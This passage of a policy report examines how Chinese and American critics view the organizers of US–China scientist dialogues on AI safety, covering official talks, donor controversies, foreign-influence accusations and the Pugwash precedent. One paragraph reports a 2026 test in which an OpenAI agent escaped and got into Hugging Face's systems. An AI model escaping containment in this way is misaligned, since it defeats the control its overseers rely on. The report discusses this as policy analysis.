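The charge that talk of existential risk favours American companies has some merit. A company that calls its product dangerous enough to end humanity is also saying that it is powerful, and governments that want to control the product will need the company's help. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, advises Washington to work closely with the leading developers in its talks with China, while keeping their commercial interests in mind.

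Dong's argument fits SAIF less well, since the companies would not welcome the registration, audits and safety spending that participants at Ditchley and Beijing asked for. A defender of Dong could answer that strict rules protect large companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors, from small ones. But the same rules would protect Alibaba and ByteDance from smaller Chinese rivals, so big companies in both countries would benefit.

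The views associated with each country also shifted. Three months before Dong's essay appeared, Singer and colleagues wrote that the American government was emphasizing the opportunities of AI over its dangers. "Global public good", the phrase that Dong treats as China's, appeared in the title of IDAIS's September 2024 Venice statement. Several Chinese institutions had used the same idea that July in a paper whose lead drafter was Xue Lan. If the phrase challenges Western dominance, an American-run dialogue helped to spread that challenge. This could also support Dong's argument, since it may show Chinese participants competing to define risk and, in this case, succeeding. In either case, SAIF did not simply impose an American vocabulary on the participants.

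Dong's account also applies to everybody, including Dong. Dong recommends giving up on a single framework for AI risk and letting different governance models compete and learn from each other, which would suit a country that objects to rules made in the West. The advice could still be good, just as a warning about loss of control can be true even when it helps the person giving it. Dong accepts that dangers can be real however people define them, and calls technical research and practical safeguards essential.

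Some of the evidence has since become harder to treat as narrative. Xiao cites a 2026 test in which an OpenAI agent escaped and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and notes that a Chinese model helped contain it. American and Chinese engineers can examine what the agent did without first agreeing on a philosophy of risk. But they can't use the incident to decide whether loss of control deserves more government attention than unemployment, and Dong's point about choice still holds for that question.

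The argument therefore gives conveners a reason to be open about having chosen which danger to discuss, a choice that organizers of conferences on jobs or discrimination also make. The argument is a better objection to how IDAIS publishes its results than to the meetings themselves. Dong wants people to acknowledge that they see the risks differently, and a statement that every signer accepts leaves those differences out. SAIF could largely meet the objection by publishing what the participants disagreed about, without changing its own view of the risk.

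In the essay, Dong calls international cooperation indispensable. The Tsinghua centre that Fu Ying leads republished it on its website less than two months after she signed the Shanghai statement. The essay therefore does not amount to Chinese hostility towards the dialogues.

### Development, American rules and closed clubs

Other Chinese writers complain about governments, though a Chinese critic could make the same complaints about SAIF. In 2024, a Chinese commentator who used to practise international law wrote in their newsletter, Geopolitechs, that the Americans at several expert discussions mainly wanted to know whether China took the existential risks of advanced models seriously. Most of the Chinese experts were more concerned with China's right to develop AI and with how far American export controls and sanctions would go.

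The newsletter defines existential risk as the use of AI to make or control weapons of mass destruction, which this report would largely class as misuse. An American and a Chinese expert at such a meeting could therefore agree that existential risk matters while one was thinking of AI systems escaping human control and the other of terrorists using AI to make chemical weapons. A facilitator who knew this could quickly clear up the confusion, but an organizer in a hurry for a statement might prefer to leave it alone.

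None of SAIF's known projects deals with sharing the benefits of AI, although this is part of its stated mission. A Chinese expert like those Geopolitechs describes might not think SAIF is biased towards the United States, but still find that IDAIS never addresses the subject they care about most.

In May 2026, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai said that China would not accept being passively folded into frameworks for assessing risk "defined unilaterally by the US", according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She was discussing the official dialogue that the two governments had just agreed to start. She shares some of the concern about AI risk, and listed loss of control in autonomous systems among the topics the governments should discuss.

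Cai's condition for cooperation was reciprocity, with both sides exchanging test methods and incident reports. SAIF's projects could meet or violate this condition. Chinese and Western institutions could keep their own safety tests if they recognized each other's, but aligning the tests would require at least one side to change. An American organizer that started from Western tests would be doing roughly what Cai objects to.

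She also warned against letting a few technological powers turn AI governance into a closed club that excludes developing countries. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese experts generally prefer the United Nations for the same reason. IDAIS does badly by this standard, because most of its signatories come from China, the United States and Canada. SAIF would deserve this complaint even if it favoured neither China nor the United States. But a discussion among thirty people can't represent the world. Geopolitechs also doubts that the UN can reach agreement on difficult questions, and recommends staying open to other channels.

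### Meetings with officials

The organizers reported the most favourable official reaction to an IDAIS text. In March 2024 participants presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials in Beijing, and *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* says that the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". FAR.AI, then SAIF's legal parent, published this account, which neither names nor quotes the officials. Politeness towards three Turing Award winners would explain some of the enthusiasm. The officials' attendance is better evidence of Beijing's attitude than their reported enthusiasm, since they would probably have stayed away from a meeting that Beijing disapproved of.

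The fullest account of the July 2025 events in Shanghai comes from Concordia AI, whose chief executive had taken part in the dialogue. Shortly before the World AI Conference opened, Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a member of the 24-person Politburo. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Craig Mundie, an adviser to Microsoft, were also there. During the conference, Hinton met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology.

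Concordia AI worked from the official summaries of these meetings. Chen said that Shanghai was coordinating development with safety, and Hinton told the ministry that AI must remain under human control. The summaries don't specify which risks were discussed, but Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, as he did in his public speeches that week. Concordia AI describes both meetings as part of Hinton's visit to China, apparently his first, and covers IDAIS separately. The officials may simply have wanted to meet a Nobel laureate, and Concordia AI quotes neither official on the dialogue or its organizers.

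### From Geneva to the official dialogue

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, two months after the IDAIS meeting in Beijing. Singer considers the talks a failure because the two sides wanted to discuss different things. He says the American side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese side brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

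The make-up of the delegations, as reported by Geopolitechs, was less clear-cut than this contrast suggests. The White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side, so it included many diplomats and security officials. The Chinese side included the ministries for science and for industry, the internet regulator and the economic planning agency. But the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led it, rather than the arms control department, which normally handles global negotiations on AI. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relationship with Washington and secondarily as a discussion of safety, which supports Singer's main point.

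The Americans also complained to their Chinese counterparts in Geneva about the misuse of AI, "particularly by China". Geopolitechs took this to mean surveillance, disinformation and violations of human rights. The IDAIS participants avoided this quarrel in London by writing only about misuse by non-state actors.

Whether the Geneva talks achieved anything is debatable. Concordia AI credits them with producing the agreement later in 2024 that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. That may give the talks too much credit, since the timing doesn't prove they led to the agreement, but the agreement makes it hard to call them a complete failure.

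The Geneva talks matter to SAIF mainly as a warning about how officials in Beijing might classify it. If those officials thought Washington wanted to discuss extreme risk instead of export controls, they could have seen an American charity focused on extreme risk as helping Washington. Neither Singer nor Geopolitechs says that anyone thought this. The talks also show that an IDAIS statement reveals little about Chinese policy. Two months after Chinese scientists signed the red lines in Beijing, their government sent a delegation to Geneva with other priorities.

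Since then, Chinese leaders have adopted more of the scientists' language. Premier Li Qiang said in July 2025 that people should always control AI. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to the official Xinhua text that MIRI quotes. He also called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control. Xiao counts safety among the speech's four main themes.

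IDAIS may have had a part in Xi's words, but it can't be credited with them. Singer and colleagues think the group around CnAISDA may have influenced Xi by early 2025, and Yao and Xue belong to both that group and the IDAIS circle. But the leadership also hears about loss of control from other people. Zheng Nanning, a former university president, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later he warned in public that AI systems in charge of their own training could become impossible for humans to predict and control. According to Concordia AI, he had not spoken publicly about such risks before.

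In May 2026, an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a respected foreign-policy institute, similarly warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. It argued that only China and the United States had the power to lead the world towards a solution. At the Paris summit in 2025, Fu Ying had said that Chinese scientists were "broadly aligned" with their foreign peers on AI safety, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*. None of these statements gives an opinion of the people who organize meetings about the risk.

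Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume official talks on AI, and the first exchange took place in September. China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held it as part of the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. In Geneva the Chinese side had connected AI with the wider US–China relationship, and this time the two governments put it on the same agenda as tariffs.

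Two days later, after Xi's state visit to Washington, they announced a standing dialogue. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes an exchange of views on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' announcements, which match almost word for word except in the name. Beijing called it the AI Dialogue, while the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a name also reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, though an American reader might take it to mean machines that outthink people.

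The details that followed came mostly from the American side. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue would include sharing methods of testing AI and a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the two leaders met in Shenzhen that month, he said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Shortly before the September agreement, Xiao had complained that Beijing had not published its own agenda, so the United States was shaping many of the proposed topics. Who sets the agenda is also the main concern about a convener, but Xiao was criticizing her own government's silence, not any unofficial organizer.

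SAIF's researchers also work on tests and procedures for incidents. This makes it safer for a Chinese scientist to accept SAIF's invitation, since his president has spoken about these subjects and his government negotiates over them. It doesn't show that Chinese officials think SAIF is impartial. They negotiate with Washington without believing it is impartial, and they went to Geneva to argue with the US government, whose export controls they wanted to end. China has also created its own forums for these discussions, including CnAISDA and, in 2026, an international organization for AI cooperation based in Shanghai. An official who shared every fear in the IDAIS statements could still prefer that Chinese scientists discuss them in those forums.

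## How American participants, officials and critics read the organizers

Since 2023 Americans have argued about who funds work on AI risk and whether anyone should discuss it with China, but almost none of that argument is about IDAIS. The Americans who attend have said little publicly about the organizers. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, FAR.AI's account of the Beijing meeting, reports what participants called for but not what they thought of the organizers. No American participant seems to have published an independent account of how SAIF or FAR.AI ran a meeting.

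The existing criticism concerns people and money around IDAIS. Some critics say that donors who fear a future AI catastrophe have too much power in Washington. Others say that campaigns against AI, or conversations with Chinese experts about it, serve Beijing. A writer for the socialist magazine Jacobin made nearly the opposite charge, that think tanks backed by one of these donors turned Washington against China. Someone who believed any of this might also distrust SAIF, but that would be their own inference.

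### Donors and their influence in Washington

In October 2023, the month of the Ditchley meeting, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The billionaires, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, finance Open Philanthropy, now SAIF's largest known donor. Open Philanthropy had effectively created the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who led the Senate's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given RAND more than $15 million that spring for research on AI and biosecurity.

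Critics quoted by Politico made two objections. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from the bias, misinformation and loss of privacy that AI already causes. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who called the catastrophic scenarios "speculative science fiction", added that Congress might deal with AI only once before losing interest. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objected to the funding. He saw a conflict of interest in letting a donor with financial ties to AI companies pay for staff who might help write the rules for those companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

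Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that it had played no active role in choosing or placing the fellows and that many of its grantees did not share its worries about catastrophe. He denied that it sought profit, and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. Politico had found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophes, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The document did not make belief a requirement, though it was unlikely to encourage sceptics to apply.

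Raji's objection would apply to SAIF more easily than Stretton's would, because SAIF does not place staff in Congress. A private meeting of thirty scientists does not take up senators' time either, but the participants address their published statements to governments, where catastrophic risk competes with bias and privacy for attention. The reply that grantees hold varied opinions also works better for Open Philanthropy, a large donor that funds a range of groups, than for SAIF, which has one mission.

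By 2025, officials who wanted few rules on AI had taken up the complaint of academics who wanted stricter rules on today's AI. That November, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of groups and traces much of their money to a few donors. Her list of donors includes Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, SAIF's two main funders, but Roytburg's article doesn't mention SAIF.

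Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had worked. In it, 83% of respondents in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in many other ways, including what their newspapers may print, so the gap is very weak evidence of the donors' influence. A better test would be whether Americans who distrust AI share the donors' worries. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, the movement behind much of this giving, told Roytburg that they mostly don't, and that people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. If he is right, a campaign to frighten the public about extinction has not achieved much.

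Open Philanthropy answered that AI had enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on them. Sacks continued his criticism, and in January 2026 he was equating calls for more safety measures with giving up the race for AI dominance, according to Fortune (2026). The technology publication Pirate Wires is concerned about how large such giving could become. It expects newly rich AI employees to give through a few grantmakers close to effective altruism, including Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called.

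During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The groups called the demands overly broad and a form of intimidation. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said someone had come to his door in Oklahoma with a demand for documents. According to Fortune (2025), he said he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk didn't fund him, but the company had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

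OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoena to another group, Encode, by pointing out that Encode had supported Musk in the lawsuit. The Decoder reports that he also said it was standard procedure for a sheriff to deliver a subpoena. Neither Encode nor the Midas Project organizes dialogues with China. A demand as broad as the one Johnston described would do more harm to a group that does organize them, because its guests speak freely only if they trust that nobody will later learn who said what.

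Trump's attack in September 2026 was aimed at companies. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that the president described himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Boak, 2026) explains that he was answering Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had all asked for more government oversight. Altman had also asked for government help with "international coordination", which is close to what SAIF exists to promote. Less than two weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed to hold official talks about AI. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) notes that neither government agreed to slow anything down. In Trump's Washington, then, Americans could talk to China about AI without giving offence as long as they didn't also ask for restraint,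 but participants in IDAIS have done both.

### The charge of serving China

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held the Capitol discussion with Xue Lan and Max Tegmark, who have both signed IDAIS statements. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) reports that Xue and another Chinese expert, Zeng Yi, joined online. Sanders asked whether Andrew Yao, a co-founder of IDAIS, was exaggerating when he spoke of existential risks.

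Several prominent Americans objected to the two Chinese AI researchers Bernie Sanders invited to discuss safety cooperation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard, according to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. The Washington Post called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones, Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports. In September, however, the administration Bessent serves agreed to hold its own talks with China about the risks and benefits of AI. Bessent's complaint in April may therefore have been less about the subject than about who was discussing it and why.

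Bessent's former speechwriter, Sam Lyman, turned the objection into a theory of foreign influence. His paper, Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), describes three channels:

- Chinese and Russian state media, which tell Americans that data centres raise their electricity bills
- a network of American non-profits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai, which opposes data centres and chip controls
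- foreign billionaires, chiefly Hansjörg Wyss and Alan Parker, whose foundations support groups that want to halt the building of data centres

Lyman presents the Sanders panel as the culmination of this campaign. He calls Xue and Zeng veteran voices of Chinese state media and says Sanders invited them to advise the United States on slowing its own AI buildout. As evidence, he lists their articles and interviews in Chinese outlets and Xue's position as a counsellor of the State Council.

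The transcript supports this only in part. Zeng did endorse a call to stop work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because nobody yet knows how to keep it safe. But he didn't limit this to American companies, and neither he nor Xue said anything about data centres. Xue denied that the two countries were in a race and suggested they look for "safe zones" where they could work together. Someone who thinks there is a race can reasonably find that self-serving, but it isn't evidence that Beijing sent him to say it.

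Lyman leaves open whether his three channels coordinate. He documents that they have similar goals, which doesn't show that they work together. Domino Theory, a news site that covered the paper, faults it for lacking rigorous independent investigation. It also quotes Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy and thinks state media are probably exploiting complaints Americans already had. Lyman's institute has interests of its own. It promotes Bitcoin and American computing infrastructure, and he used to work for Riot Platforms, a company in both businesses.

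In July the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published Rosen (2026), *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*. Rosen had stronger evidence of deception than Lyman, because OpenAI had just caught users in China secretly using its models to write posts against American data centres and tariffs. But OpenAI found no sign that the posts had spread meaningfully beyond the operation's own accounts, and Rosen concedes that the campaign seems to have had little effect. He still says the campaign makes Sanders's efforts look "even more reprehensible", though he doesn't connect Xue or Zeng with the covert posts.

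Members of Congress took up the data-centre allegations. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate the Singham network (Nomani 2026, *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid*). Representative Brett Guthrie asked the FBI for information, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Notorious, China-Based American Mogul Is Running Shadowy Influence Campaign*. In September two House committee chairmen, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, alleged that the Chinese Communist Party was exploiting tax-exempt groups to turn Americans against data centres, and urged the Internal Revenue Service to investigate (Nomani and Mizell 2026, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*).

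| Critic | Whom or what they accuse | What they say it did |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Policy Institute, May 2026 | State media, the Singham network, Wyss, Parker's foundation, Xue and Zeng | Helped Beijing by opposing American data centres or chip controls, or by speaking for Chinese policy |
| Cotton and Guthrie, June 2026 | Foreign influence efforts, above all the Singham network | Stirred up opposition to data centres |
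| Rosen, July 2026 | Covert Chinese users of OpenAI's models, Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Manipulated the data-centre debate, or unwittingly helped China |
| Smith and Moolenaar, September 2026 | Tax-exempt groups that they link to China | Campaigned against data centres |

Neither paper names SAIF, FAR.AI, IDAIS or any other organizer of scientists' dialogues, and the press accounts of the lawmakers' letters don't mention any. The allegations about Singham concern his money and the groups that received it, and none of SAIF's known funding comes from him. An attack on Xue isn't an attack on the organizers of IDAIS meetings just because he attended them.

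One of Lyman's remedies, a law requiring American non-profits to disclose foreign money they spend on policy advocacy, could still affect SAIF. Tallinn is Estonian, so the law might cover his gifts if officials decided that the consensus statements were advocacy. Lyman doesn't name Tallinn, and this is an inference from the proposal's wording. Disclosure would reveal little new, because the fund that handles Tallinn's grants already publishes them.

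The critics leave room for some talks with China. Lyman accepts that the two governments may one day have to negotiate about safe AI, but wants Americans to keep foreign influence out of their debate until then. This puts conveners of unofficial dialogues in an awkward position, because those dialogues are meant to let experts from both countries influence each other before their governments are ready to negotiate.

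### Did the same donors help bring about the chip controls?

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Jacobin's 2024 article *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* contends that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, appeared to have "carefully directed" the ban. If so, SAIF's largest donor, which funded CSET, would have paid for the work behind a policy many Chinese scientists resent.

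This claim is true only if Open Philanthropy funded CSET, people from CSET reached posts where they could shape the controls, and they used those posts to carry out CSET's plan. Politico confirmed the funding. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before it opened in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, which together made up nearly all of CSET's money. That $97 million is more than 80 times what Open Philanthropy is known to have given SAIF.

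Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, later oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House. Jacobin adds that senior officials, while at CSET, had argued for using export rules to hold back Chinese AI.

On the evidence Jacobin gives, CSET's alumni probably influenced the controls, but "directed" goes too far. The officials' earlier writings show that they wanted such controls, and their posts let them press for them. This doesn't show that a think tank wrote the policy, still less that its donor asked for it. An administration that already meant to restrict chips would naturally hire people who had written in favour of doing so. Washington had also begun restricting chips earlier. The Free Beacon notes that Trump barred companies using American technology from making chips for the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE more than a year before November 2021. Jacobin's case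 would be much stronger with a CSET draft that matched the final rule, or an official's account of where the rule's details came from.

CSET does not seem to have replied directly to Jacobin. It had told Politico in 2023 that it kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, which answers a charge about donors but not one about former staff. This defence only partly helps SAIF. If Open Philanthropy really leaves its grantees alone, it bears less responsibility for what CSET's people did about chips, but it also can't promise a Chinese guest that its other grantees will be friendly to China.

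Sacks thinks the donors' money is causing America to lose the race with China, while a writer in Jacobin thinks it made the race more hostile. They can't both be right about what the donors want, but a donor can fund both a think tank whose alumni favour chip controls and a dialogue that brings Chinese scientists to Venice, because someone who fears AI catastrophe might want to slow Chinese laboratories and also cooperate with them.

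In September 2026, Amodei publicly urged the United States to keep its chip controls and also said that slowing AI down worldwide would require cooperation with China. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Beijing's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering" and that the state newspaper Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook". A Chinese guest who had read Jacobin could fear that SAIF was the cooperative part of the same strategy, with one grantee helping to deny China chips while another asked Chinese scientists to accept red lines.

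No Chinese participant is known to have said this, and there is some evidence against assuming they think it. According to Lyman, the Chinese broadcaster CGTN summarized Xue in February 2025 as arguing that the chip restrictions were counterproductive. Five months later he signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, so either he didn't know about the link between SAIF's donor and CSET, or it didn't bother him enough to stay away.

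Chinese readers can also separate a Western writer's fears about AI from his views on trade. In January 2026, an influential Chinese technology account on WeChat summarized an earlier Amodei essay faithfully and earnestly, and called him "gentle and elegant" despite his support for chip controls. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) cites this as an example of a surprisingly warm reception. But the audience extends beyond technology enthusiasts, and many people in China find warnings of AI doom remote and distinctly Western, according to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). The connection to chip controls would probably trouble an official who already felt that way more than an engineer who shared Amodei's fears.

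### Talks as an American interest

Some Americans with long experience of China support talks for reasons unrelated to effective altruism. Jeannette Chu handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. At an Asia Society event in July 2026, she called dialogue with Chinese officials about AI a matter of "self-preservation" for the United States, because it shows Americans where China is going, how it is getting there and where it is failing. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) describes this as the view of former senior officials who had worked on China. These officials were discussing the planned talks between governments and didn't endorse IDAIS.

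Chu's argument should carry weight with Americans who suspect that talks are naive, since a former export-control official is hard to dismiss as soft on China. She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". It is a poor argument for SAIF, though, because a Chinese scientist who heard an organizer of IDAIS make it would have good reason to stop talking. A government can openly use a dialogue to learn about its rival, because each side expects the other to do the same, but an impartial convener can promise only what both sides could accept, such as a better understanding of each other's safety work.

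Other Americans have avoided the problem by going to China openly as Americans. In late April 2026, Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network and Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) went there to discuss loss of control. They travelled as private citizens, but they write in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) that they "made the American case" about the risk. They also listened to their counterparts and concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue in both countries' interests.

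The trip shows that people can hold much the same fear as SAIF and present it as an American concern, which makes a charge of disloyalty harder to sustain. But the three gave up any claim to speak for both sides, and SAIF can't give up that claim while it invites Chinese and American scientists to sign one text. The trip also doesn't provide an independent opinion of SAIF, because IAPS published the guidance that Fynn Heide co-wrote, and Elmgren has written about Chinese AI safety with another of its co-authors.

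### The risk of meeting an adversary

Heide and his colleagues wrote in 2023 that attending a dialogue might harm the participants. Guest and colleagues warned that observers could see meetings between Americans and Chinese as "illegitimate or treacherous", which could hurt a participant's career and credibility. Officials might also conclude that private citizens were trying to conduct foreign policy on the government's behalf. They feared that in either case people who cared about AI safety would lose influence over how companies and governments develop AI, which would undermine the dialogue's purpose.

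Even if the convener is fair, a congressman could object to a scientist's attending. An employer might also worry that its staff would let slip how to build more capable systems. Guest and colleagues thought this worry could make institutions less willing to let people attend. Either concern might help explain why so few employees of American AI companies have signed an IDAIS statement, but none of the companies has said so.

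The guidance suggests organizers point out that rivals have often talked to reduce a shared danger, present the meeting as favouring no country, remind everyone that participants speak only for themselves, and keep the discussion on AI rather than on relations between the two governments. It also suggests inviting guests from third countries, so that the meeting looks less like a private American–Chinese negotiation, and including both hawks and doves, so that the group is harder to portray as uniformly friendly towards a rival.

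IDAIS has followed the advice about third countries, as the Canadian and European names on its statements show. A list of names and employers doesn't show whether it has invited hawks. Guest and colleagues also suggested that organizers consider keeping some or all names from the public, though not from governments. They noted that secrecy protects nervous guests but denies others credit for working on safety. IDAIS gives signatories credit by publishing their names. Guests who don't sign can remain unknown, so an American with a security clearance or a cautious employer could in principle attend without being named.

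The reaction to the Sanders panel comes closest to testing these fears. Lyman and Rosen attacked Sanders, who convened it, and the Chinese experts who spoke. Neither mentioned Tegmark, an American professor who appeared beside those experts and agreed with much of what they said. This suggests that a convener may run a greater political risk than an American scientist who attends. But this is only one case, and an unusual one, because Sanders is a famous politician who had just proposed a moratorium on data centres and held the event publicly in the Capitol. SAIF has proposed no such measure and has never held an IDAIS meeting in the United States.

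Since official US–China talks began in September 2026, it has been harder to call a scientist treacherous for discussing AI safety with Chinese colleagues, because American officials are doing the same with their Chinese counterparts. But it may be easier to accuse private citizens of getting in the government's way, because Washington now has a negotiating position they could appear to undercut. Discussions among scientists would give little ground for that complaint, though presenting a finished statement to senior Chinese officials, as participants did in Beijing in 2024, would give more.

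## The Pugwash conferences, an earlier convener with a cause

During the Cold War, American scientists who met Soviet colleagues faced many of the accusations that organizers of AI dialogues now fear. Their best-known meetings were the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, which began in 1957 and continue today. The organizers had publicly warned of the danger of these weapons before they invited anyone, and their first donor was a man many Americans distrusted. In a Noema article on the Venice meeting, a co-founder of the institute that co-hosted it compared IDAIS with Pugwash. Historians can read the Pugwash organizers' minutes and private letters and some of the Soviet files, so they know far more about how each side saw Pugwash than outsiders know about how each side sees SAIF.

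### From a manifesto to a conference

On 9 July 1955, in London, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement that he, Albert Einstein and nine others had signed. They warned that the hydrogen bomb endangered the human race, and called on scientists to hold a conference about it. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe how Russell, a staunch anti-communist, worked on the plan with Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and open communist. Two years later, 22 people met for the conference in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, Canada. That December a small Continuing Committee took over as convener. From 1958 it had three members each from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union.

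The organizers argued that scientists shared a "common language of science" and could put politics aside while they talked. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London who was secretary general until 1973, said the participants represented "nobody but ourselves". Kraft and Sachse call these claims myths. They think the leaders knew this, but valued the claims for bringing people to the meetings and keeping them coming after bad ones. The committee also insisted that it was politically neutral, by which it meant that it favoured neither bloc, since it plainly had a view on nuclear weapons.

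Russell found politics hard to put aside. Lüscher recounts in *Party, Peers, Publicity* (2020) that in October 1956 Russell met Aleksandr Topchiev, a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, in a Welsh village. Russell said that the conference would avoid disputed political questions and pass only unanimous resolutions. He then asked Topchiev about Hungary, where an uprising had begun two days earlier. Topchiev said he could hardly tell, because he had no Soviet newspapers and the English ones contradicted each other.

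The organizers also tried to make the group look more centrist by leaving Eric Burhop, a physicist known for his left-wing views, out of the count of participants. He had helped plan the first meeting and attended it. ISYP's *What is Pugwash?*, a page from the organization's student wing, still gives the number of participants as 22.

### Cyrus Eaton's money

Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland industrialist, paid for the first two conferences alone. Russell had not accepted his offer in 1955, because Eaton wanted the meeting at his lodge in Pugwash, his home village. The organizers planned to meet in New Delhi instead, but the Suez crisis disrupted travel and they went back to Eaton. Sachse (2020), in *Patronage Impossible*, shows how much they came to depend on him. His office staff typed up papers overnight, nearly 1,000 pages at the second conference, and sent the proceedings around the world.

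Eaton kept a high public profile. He held other meetings at the lodge, which people also called Pugwash conferences, and few journalists distinguished them from the scientists' series. In a television interview in May 1958, he compared American domestic surveillance unfavourably with Hitler's. Two years later, a summit in Paris collapsed and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, insulted President Eisenhower at a press conference. The next day Khrushchev waited at the airport for Eaton and his wife, gave her his flowers and chatted with them in front of the cameras for twenty minutes. That summer Eaton accepted the Lenin Peace Prize, a Soviet award, at a ceremony in Pugwash.

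Members of Congress threatened Eaton with a subpoena and the Logan Act. Yet in those same years the US government was building its own secret nuclear shelter under a hotel owned by his railway, so some officials evidently trusted him.

Eugene Rabinowitch, an American biophysicist on the committee, complained about Eaton's publicity within months of the first meeting. He and his American colleagues feared that they looked like Eaton's puppets. Other donors were reluctant to help, partly because of Eaton, so the organizers needed his money. The Ford Foundation found Pugwash too political and assumed that Eaton was already paying for it. The organizers raised $24,000 from about a dozen donors to send Americans to the 1958 conference in Austria, and $10,000 of that came from Eaton.

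The Soviet members of the committee did not share this alarm. Topchiev pointed out that there would have been no conferences without Eaton, and thought a competent press officer could correct any false impressions. Eaton's reputation hurt Pugwash in Washington but not in Moscow, so the committee disagreed about how serious the problem was.

### What the Senate staff alleged

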